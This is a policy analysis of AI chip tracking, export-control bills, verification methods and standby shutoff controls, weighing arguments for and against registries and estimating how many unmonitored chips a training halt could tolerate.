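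IFP leaves a set of "if-then" rules for later. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and set a threshold for each. As an illustration only, IFP suggests a threshold of an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making AI safer. This "pacing" is much weaker than a halt, since the chips would keep running and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

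A rule this selective is harder to check than a complete stop, because permitted safety research can look much like forbidden research into more capable models. IFP thinks the United States could enforce such rules at home today through the threat of legal action, but an international agreement would currently require large-scale inspections or closing data centers. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become "a euphemism for pausing". Six of its 23 recommendations therefore concern verification, to give governments an option between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

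Three of the four main approaches that IFP describes also appear in MIRI's treaty paper: power meters, chips that report their own use, and rerunning a sample of the work. The fourth is a trusted AI system that would examine confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. None of these is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology, and nobody knows whether power meters would still work if an operator tried to make training look like inference.

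To speed up this work, IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The consortium would lend hardware to researchers, offer prizes and build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. The most interesting idea is a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run models but not pretrain any. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for catching another team doing so. IFP admits that no contest could match what a major power's intelligence service would attempt. But it would reveal some weaknesses before two governments had to depend on the equipment, when discovering them would do much more damage.

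A chip registry plays a minor role in the 23 recommendations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, would collect customer information from chipmakers and use it to maintain the registry. The first purpose is to keep chips away from untrustworthy buyers, but IFP says the records would also support verification. IFP doesn't ask companies to consolidate their chips. It would rely on spies, satellite images and records of the chip supply chain to find data centers that foreign governments hide.

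In a halt, this registry would help the United States much more than it would help China trust the United States, because it would be an American list kept by the agency that restricts sales to China. IFP wants to tighten those restrictions so that the American lead in AI grows from about eight months to more than two years, partly to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. It also wants the two governments to discuss which verification technologies they would accept. A larger lead could give the United States time to be careful and give China a reason to negotiate. But it could also convince China that the whole effort is meant to hold it back, and China might then refuse to declare its chips.

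### How much to build depends on whether anyone will use it

People who expect to use the controls have reason to build more of them in advance. MIRI considers a halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction, so it sees building the off switch as the first step toward one. The AI Futures Project also wants governments to use its controls, although it gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to a summary by the Japanese company Timewell (2026). IFP wants controls available in case the country needs them, which it may never do. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* probably include people with each of these views.

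Even people who expect a slowdown disagree about how strict it should be. In the online discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that controls on data centers would fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research as well. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. But he was open to them if politicians were willing, and he said that Plan S, the stricter alternative in the AI Futures Project's scenario, "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue more slowly, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would also make the registry easier to run, since Plan A allows the number of chips to keep growing.

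If a crisis came two years from now and the United States had followed IFP's advice in full, officials would have a list of American chip sales, some tested monitoring equipment and draft thresholds. The chips would still be wherever their owners had put them, and China might have no comparable list. Officials would be in a good position to negotiate limits over a year or so. But a halt within weeks would require inspectors and shutoff controls already in place at the largest data centers, and these are much harder to justify as a precaution.

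## The case for tracking chips without planning a halt

Most of the American politicians who want to track AI chips want the United States to lead AI development rather than stop it, and they suspect that China is getting chips it may not legally buy. Their bills have come much closer to becoming law than anything MIRI or the AI Futures Project has proposed. If those bills also produced the records a halt would need, supporters of a halt could get a registry without first convincing Congress that superintelligence is dangerous.

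### The argument from export controls

American companies already need a license to ship advanced AI chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants to keep the best ones out of China altogether. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he argued that advanced chips power the AI race and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority".

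But a license controls only the sale. Suppose a company in Malaysia legally buys 2,000 chips for its own data center and sells half of them to a Chinese firm a month later. Neither the American seller nor the Commerce Department finds out unless somebody tells them. Smuggling networks and front companies keep getting around the controls, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release on the Chip Security Act from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. If chips could report their location, or inspectors could count them at the buyer's site, the resale would be much harder to hide.

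The case for tracking is strong partly because tracking would require so little. The rules on who may have the chips already exist, and tracking would help officials enforce them. People can support it without accepting a forecast about superintelligence, and honest buyers could keep using their chips as before. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's own costs at only ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

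Tracking might lead to more exports. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would consider whether to loosen export rules for chips with security features. The AI OVERWATCH Act, Banks's bill, would speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). A government that can check where chips end up can more safely let companies sell them to more countries. That gives chipmakers a commercial reason to accept tracking, which most plans for a halt do not offer.

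### Megaspeed and the evidence of smuggling

The most prominent recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the allegations, which come partly from The New York Times. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

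A listing does not establish guilt or show how many chips reached China. Smugglers hide their sales, so any total for the trade is an estimate, and the few known cases could be part of a small trade or a very large one. Supporters of tracking can fairly reply that they want to remove this uncertainty. With a reliable location check, officials would not have needed months to learn whether Megaspeed's chips were still in its data centers. But the uncertainty also means nobody can say how much tracking would slow Chinese AI.

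The case also became a political scandal over personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. According to Lau and colleagues, the scandal strengthened efforts to put chip restrictions into the annual defense bill.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a third bill, on chipmaking equipment. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, 2026. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed very little. As of December 4, Congress had neither passed the defense bill nor released its final text. Congress has passed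 a defense bill every year for half a century, so all three bills will probably become law, but the White House can still lobby for changes.

The final wording may differ from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on June 28. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or moves from one foreign owner or country to another. The mechanism has to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country such as China. The secretary could choose among several kinds:

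- Inspectors visit the buyer's site periodically and count the chips.
- An American company, or another company the secretary considers reliable, attests that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them.
- The chip answers signals from a trusted server, which uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is.
- Some other method shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

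The third method depends on the speed of light. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away:

10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore, because the two cities are about 4,500 kilometers apart. Its owner could delay the answer but not speed it up. However, a smuggler who copied the secret key that identifies the chip could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer in its place, so the method depends on keeping the key secret.

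Huizenga's version would give the government no new way to stop chips remotely. One clause states that nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require a feature that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The clause does not ban such features, since another clause leaves the department's existing enforcement powers intact.

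The reporting rules became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would have required the department to make companies report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they found evidence of tampering. In Huizenga's June version, the department "may" require these reports.

Rehman, who supports the bill and disclaims any legal expertise, has two other complaints. The first is that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can bring chips back for the count or move suspicious equipment out of the building. This worry is reasonable, but the department could fix the problem in its own rules. The second is that the requirements could take effect slowly. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory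 until December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess better ones and could take two more years to require them, so these improvements might not be in place if a halt is needed before 2030.

### Sales to China and rented chips

While the Chip Security Act deals with chips that go astray after a sale, the AI OVERWATCH Act deals with which sales the government may approve. The version that Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the Senate in April would require Commerce Department certifications and 30 days' notice to Congress before the department licensed advanced chips for countries of concern. It would also write into law the ban on selling those countries the most capable chips. Eastland reports that this ban would last at least 18 months and cover chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200. Lau and colleagues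 describe a revised version with a permanent ban, so the ban's length will be uncertain until there is a final text.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The department set conditions for such sales in January 2026 and then considered them case by case. By May 11 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, the total is nearly 6 percent of Epoch AI's count of the world's stock in January.

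None of the 880,000 chips licensed for sale to China had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there. A registry based on license records would therefore have wrongly listed those chips as being in China. A registry also needs to record deliveries, because a license shows only what a buyer may receive.

The approvals also complicate the smuggling argument, because an administration that was ready to send China hundreds of thousands of H200s cannot easily claim that each smuggled one endangers the country. Warren's position is more consistent, since she wants to stop both the legal sales and the smuggling. Eastland reports that she also wants every exported chip "tagged" so that officials can tell which country it ends up in.

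Chinese developers can use even tagged chips without bringing them into China. A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and train a model over the internet, and a location check would not reveal this. The AI OVERWATCH Act includes provisions against such remote access. The Commerce Department acted sooner, issuing an interim rule on November 16 that addresses Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centers.

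### Nvidia's own location checks

The chip industry at first resisted compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that in private technical discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relayed his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

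Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more believable. In December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Eastland reports that the software can track the processors' locations so that the US government can audit them.

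So some form of tracking is feasible on chips that Nvidia already sells, at least with a cooperative customer. It is less clear whether tracking would work against a smuggler, and Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia's requirement also depends on its own contracts, which it can change. The requirement applies to neoclouds abroad, so it would not add to what officials know about hyperscalers or about data centers in the United States.

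### How much of a halt registry this would produce

If the Chip Security Act passes in the form Huizenga offered in June, and in 2029 a president orders American developers to stop all frontier training, the Commerce Department will be able to look up the chips only if it has started a list. Huizenga's version allows the secretary to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from designers, manufacturers, sellers and others in the trade, but doesn't require the secretary to do so. Rehman wants the record made compulsory because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later".

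If the department did keep the fullest record the bill allows, it would still have large gaps:

| Chips | What officials could learn under the June 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD chips exported after the rules begin | Probably the user, and the country or site, depending on the mechanism |
| Chips exported earlier | No mechanism unless they change hands or move again, but the department could verify and record them |
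| Google's own chips in its data centers abroad | Possibly only Google's attestation that it can account for them |
| Any company's chips in the United States | Nothing |
| Chips made in China by Chinese companies | Nothing |

The fourth row matters most for this president's order. Huizenga's version explicitly does not direct the secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, but a halt on American developers would have to begin with American data centers. A company could train the largest model in the world in Texas without any of its chips appearing in the record. The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, since revoked, would have been more useful for this purpose.

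The bill defines the covered chips by their export classification and their use in data centers, whether Nvidia or another company makes them. Google designs its own AI chips, and a powerful enough one would be covered once Google exported it. But the bill would let an American company vouch for chips that it continuously controls. That is a sensible way to prevent smuggling, since Google has little reason to smuggle its own chips to China. It is less useful for a halt, because officials would need to know where the chips are, and an attestation that none are missing does not give their location.

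Location checks have a similar limit. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore shows that it is not in Beijing, but someone who has to switch it off needs a street address. More servers nearby would narrow the area, and on-site inspections would provide the address, but the bill lets the secretary accept less precise checks.

Like any registry, the record also would not show how a chip was being used, and for rented chips it might list only the cloud company. The November rule on overseas data centers goes further because it depends on who rents the chips, but it targets Chinese developers, and a halt would also have to cover American ones.

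The gaps would be even wider if the halt were a joint one with China. The bill covers American exports, so it would not help anyone find chips that Chinese companies made for themselves. Its sponsors worry instead about competition from those chips. Huizenga's version would let the secretary suspend the tracking rules if, among other conditions, they put American chips at too great a disadvantage against untracked foreign ones. Tight export controls also reduce what American officials can learn about chips in China. If Tencent had legally received 150,000 H200s, officials would at least have known the buyer and the number, but they may not learn either if Tencent buys Chinese chips instead.

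### Extending the rules to chips in the United States

The missing parts are mostly legal rather than technical. An Nvidia chip in Ohio could presumably run the same location software as one in Norway, so Congress could extend the rules to domestic chips without new technology. By then the Commerce Department would have some experience with tracking, and companies would have systems for reporting to it. The department would still need far more people. Shavit's inspection scheme called for more than 200, and the ten employees in the Budget Office's estimate would handle regulations, license applications and reports.

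Congress would also need a reason to track chips that never leave the country. Export control is a better reason than a future halt, which most of the bill's supporters would not accept. A smuggler can buy 500 chips from a reseller in Texas and ship them out under a false label without applying for a license. If companies add location checks only to chips they officially export, the smuggled chips may have none. A senator who cared only about China could therefore support a domestic registry, which would include many of the chips that a halt would need to cover.

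## The case against registries and standby controls

Standby controls range from a list of serial numbers to a switch that would let Beijing turn off a data center in Ohio. Most objections are strong against some of these controls and weak against others. Nvidia's complaint, for example, is about switches rather than lists.

### Shutoffs as a security hole

After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. Nvidia denied it, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that no chip should ever have a backdoor or a kill switch.

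Reber argues that a built-in shutoff is a vulnerability, whoever it is meant for. Security engineers normally layer several safeguards so that no single failure can bring down a system. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who learns how to trigger it can disable every chip that has it. Reber calls it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors also run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked quickly to remove them, but a kill-switch law would require companies to add a flaw.

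His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them. Researchers found weaknesses that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's access made users trust it less.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since a Chinese customer is unlikely to buy a chip that the US government can turn off. But the argument is just as strong without that motive, because every hostile intelligence service would want the key to a shutoff shared by millions of chips.

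Most of the proposed controls put nothing in the chip, so Reber's objection barely applies to registries, inspections or MIRI's consolidation plan, which relies mainly on people on site. He also accepts monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence roughly fits that description, although a customer who has to install it to keep buying chips is under pressure to consent. A registry would create a smaller security risk of its own, because a saboteur with a stolen copy would know the address of every large cluster.

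Plan A's mutual shutoff makes it more exposed to the objection. Both governments would know about the shutoff software, so it would not be a secret backdoor, and it would run in heavily secured data centers rather than hospital scanners. These precautions reduce the danger, but a thief with the right key could still stop a large part of the world's AI. Plan A's supporters can only answer that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous. The plan's cruder initial killswitches may be safer, if somebody has to be in the building to operate them.

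### Surveillance and the comparison with medicines

The writer Ramez Naam called Plan A's restrictions "a recipe for authoritarianism" in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is intended to prevent authoritarianism, but he thinks its proposals would produce it.

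Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A's monitoring would detect a government that broke the agreement but would do little to prevent a government from abusing the monitoring. He singles out the "network taps" that would let auditors see what data centers are doing. The AI Futures Project quotes his critique at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

A critical blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the taps would let governments read nearly everything people ask an AI system and everything it answers. The plan also predicts that most of the economy will run on AI. If someone used AI to organize a strike or plan an election campaign, the government could read those exchanges.

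Plan A does promise "zero data retention" for some consumers, meaning that the AI company would keep no record of their conversations. But according to the same post, the full promise would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. (The world's stock in January 2026 was about 15 million H100-equivalents.) If all three groups reached their limits, the full promise would cover about a millionth of the total. The post adds that Plan A has elaborate measures to keep the two countries from leaving the agreement, but none to make either of them respect privacy.

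In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the surveillance charge by comparing chips to controlled medicines. He distinguishes what a rule does to the product from what its enforcement does to everyone else. The ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. The rules on Xanax led to none of these, even though they put every sale on record. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most people never notice the system.

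Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce than Xanax rules, because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most tightly regulated in the country. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers, much as banks do, and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers. As far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom objected to these requirements.

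This answers the objection to registries and inspections. They would put demands on chip factories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters, and somebody with a laptop would have nothing to report. Belfield made a similar point in The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024), noting that governments already track many economic transactions.

The comparison doesn't work for the taps, because a tap could show what people asked about their marriage or their politics, while a pharmacy database shows only which pills they bought. Alexander answers that AI companies already read some of these conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada killed eight people in February, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to alert the police to the shooter's account. Users do have little privacy now, but officials who want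 such records usually have to go through the company, which can demand a reason and fight the request in court. A tap could let officials get the records without going through the company.

The AI Futures Project says that the US government can already see into American data centers if it wants to, and that the taps would give the public and other countries a similar view. This partly answers the objection, since a government that others can watch may find it harder to misuse AI in secret. But in the discussion below the project's reply to Krier, one of its members conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now. He wrote that this "is a genuine downside" for anyone who expects it to go badly.

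The AI Futures Project conceded in its reply to the critical blog post that Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI use had zero data retention. Officials enforcing a halt could measure power use and network traffic without reading anyone's messages, but inspectors who reran a sample of the computing work would see its contents.

### Open-weight models

People who don't want a company or a government reading their conversations can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A law firm could run it on its own servers, and a cloud company could attract customers by promising to keep no records. The blog post compares this with strong encryption. Even people who never use it benefit, because they could switch to it if they had to, and because the government can't treat everyone who uses it as a suspect.

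A chip registry would not affect these models, but consolidation could. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, the law firm could still run a small model in its office. But the largest models need perhaps a few dozen chips, so the firm would have to run those in a building with inspectors.

Plan A would go further and stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. The reason is that users can remove these models' safeguards "with minimal effort", as the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* puts it, and nobody can recall the weights once released. But the Centre also warns that without alternatives of its own, Europe would depend permanently on foreign providers, and it wants governments to pursue openness and safety together.

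Alexander admits that the ban is "a genuine cost to freedom" but thinks it may turn out to be a small one, because the newest open-weight models already cost over $100 million to train. If a model costs $10 billion in 2030, few companies will want to give it away. He adds that the ban would not require searching anyone's computer, since it would apply to the companies that train the models.

Plan A would make companies publish their research and training code instead of their models' weights. The AI Futures Project argues that code is easier to check for a hidden agenda than weights, which are an unreadable mass of numbers. Some readers disagreed, and one said he would rather have the weights if he were auditing a model today, because more methods exist for studying them. A member of the project then acknowledged that outsiders would not be able to audit most of the training data directly.

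Published code could therefore help outsiders hold AI companies to account, but it would not restore the law firm's privacy, because the firm doesn't have the chips to train a model from the code. The project has also said that Plan A would still work without the ban. So governments could track and consolidate chips while leaving open-weight models legal, though this would lead to more misuse.

### Who gains power from consolidation

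Consolidation would let a few governments decide who may use large numbers of chips, and it would make the companies with approved buildings hard to compete with. Krier argues that governments, more than commerce, have usually been responsible for the worst abuses of power. If AI companies are becoming too powerful, he thinks transferring that power to the state is no solution.

A reader of the critical blog post argued more generally that any plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves. The United States and China could adopt Plan A's chip controls without its protections for everyone else, and both governments might prefer that version.

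MIRI accepts that its treaty could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues think it would still create "less risk than the current trajectory", since a race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. Some research supports the idea that AI is already concentrating power. The research group Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence in American data centers, and gives the example of the United States producing 99 percent of the world's economic output. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

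But in its reply, MIRI only weighs one danger against another. A government could still abuse its control of the chips, and someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has no reason to accept that risk. Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

Plan A includes rules meant to answer this objection. Other countries would get a share of the world's computing power in exchange for joining, and published research would help smaller companies catch up with the leaders. All companies would face the same limit on how capable their models could be. Plan A predicts that if governments followed it, by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading company. That would spread power much more widely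 than a race is likely to.

Governments may be hard to persuade to follow the whole plan. Alexander worries that a government could ban open-weight models and then never require companies to publish their research. In *Introducing Plan A*, he calls the inclusion of other countries "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. He is probably right that the chip controls would work without it, but this means Washington and Beijing could exclude other countries without losing anything they need.

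The design of the shutoff also affects who gains from it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes a button that stops everyone's chips from one that lets its owner stop other people's chips and keep using his own. The first concentrates power much less, because whoever presses it also loses the use of their own chips. Buterin thinks that Plan A's mutual shutoff is closer to the first kind. A national regulator that could suspend one company's license and leave its competitor running would have the second kind.

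### Falling behind a rival

The Trump administration has treated AI mainly as a race to win. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* summed up the approach as "Build, Baby, Build!", and President Trump withdrew Biden's proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes this as a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it. The plan also calls for a financial market in computing power, with spot and forward trading like that for commodities. A license that listed every user of a cluster would fit poorly with such a market, since the users might change every day.

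One argument against these controls is that the safest policy is never to build a way to stop the US AI industry. If China had no equivalent, a nervous president might halt US development after a frightening incident while Chinese developers kept training. MIRI itself estimates that the nearest Chinese developer would catch up in about six months. Carnegie warns that authoritarian countries would gain the means to reshape the world order if they got ahead in AI.

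This is a weak argument against a registry, which slows nobody down and could help keep American chips out of China. The argument would apply to a registry only if keeping records made a pause more likely.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s, people serving the industry's interests have used the idea of an AI race mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and antitrust reforms. That is a reason for suspicion, but self-interested companies can still be right about China. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025) argues that the Action Plan makes a catastrophe more likely by setting off a nationalistic competition. This argument also weighs one risk against a larger one, and an American who agreed with it could still fear what China would do during an American halt.

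The better reply is that the United States and China should stop together, as MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose. If China agreed and each country could verify that the other had stopped, neither would fall behind by stopping. Alexander thinks China would have good reason to agree, because it is currently behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

According to the critical blog post, China may see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history, because the American lead is only about eight months and China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Others quoted by Mowshowitz expect China to accept equality with the United States but not second place, and the United States to insist on staying first. The AI Futures Project conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason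 to.

Even if China were willing to cooperate, it might refuse the mutual shutoff. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can see them. Nothing comparable would detect dangerous AI, and experts would probably disagree about whether it existed. A country might also benefit from triggering the shutoff in an unrelated dispute. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could come out ahead despite losing its own chips. Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disputes before one side triggers the shutoff. In its scenario, when regulators disagree about a risky new training method, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until they reach a deal. Plan A says that more structure was considered and rejected, and it invites better ideas.

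## How many chips can stay unmonitored before a halt fails

Inspectors cannot watch every AI chip, so any plan for a halt has to leave some unmonitored. MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Whether that limit is sensible depends on how long it would take to train a dangerous model on the exempt chips.

### Training time on a small cluster

The length of a training run is its size divided by the speed of the cluster:

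training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × effective speed per chip)

The effective speed is what a chip sustains in practice. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and would keep the chips at half their peak speed. Each H100 then performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. An exempt cluster would reach the draft's approval limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week and its ban at 10²⁴ in about two years:

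10²² FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) ≈ 625,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) ≈ 62.5 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner of 16 chips could therefore pass the lower limit in a week, probably without anyone noticing. Passing the upper limit would take a run that MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls unprecedentedly long, and somebody might detect it. A less skilled cheater, who used 16-bit arithmetic and ran the chips at 40 percent of their peak, would need about five years to pass the upper limit.

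Larger clusters finish sooner in proportion to their size. At MIRI's assumed speed, the times are:

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | 19 months |

At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $30 million, which a company or a rich individual could afford. The cluster would exceed the draft's limit on training compute in under two weeks, but it would take 16 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Epoch AI has given for the largest training runs.

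### Which level of training is dangerous

One critic of the draft used that figure to argue that 16 chips is far too strict. The critic assumed each chip would run at half the speed MIRI assumed, and calculated that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly 2,000 years on 16 H100s, much longer than any ban is likely to last. Runs of that size had already happened without causing a catastrophe. The critic therefore suggested a limit of about 64 chips, which would take about 50 years to match the best existing models even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. Another objection in the same discussion was that 16 chips don't have enough memory to train a frontier model.

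Turning the formula around gives the number of chips that can safely stay unmonitored:

safe number = dangerous FLOP ÷ (effective speed per chip × required delay)

Suppose governments want any secret training run to take at least two years. At MIRI's assumed chip speed, they can exempt 16 chips from monitoring if training becomes dangerous at 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,600 if it does at 10²⁶, and about 8,000 if it does at 5 × 10²⁶. MIRI and its critic disagree about how much training produces a dangerous model, but they agree on the arithmetic, apart from a factor of two in the chip speed.

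MIRI accepts that today's frontier models, trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, do not yet pose the danger a halt is meant to prevent. It still sets the limit below them because the usual forecasting method cannot show how much training compute would make a model dangerous. Developers can use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but that measure has no established connection to what the model can do in the real world. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking hard. It also expects a treaty to take effect one or two years after the proposal, when a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would produce a better model than it does now.

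The critic is right that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using today's methods is very unlikely to be catastrophic, since much larger runs have not been. MIRI's limit makes sense mainly as a safety margin. It is 500 times smaller than the largest runs, and how long that margin lasts depends on how quickly methods improve.

The two-year delay also applies only to training a model from scratch. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues set a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of these older models. Sixteen H100s would reach that cap in about ten weeks. The draft therefore protects much less against improvements to an existing model than the two-year figure suggests.

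The calculation fails if a dangerous model already exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Sastry and colleagues estimated a few dozen. But the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so an exempt cluster of that size could probably run one. After a leak, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

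### How better algorithms shrink the safe number

If better algorithms cut the training needed for a dangerous model by a factor *g* every year, the safe number of chips falls with it:

safe number after *t* years = 16 ÷ *g*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study by Ho and others. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year and 2 after two. If governments left it at 16, a secret run that takes two years today would take eight months if started a year from now, and less than three months if started a year after that.

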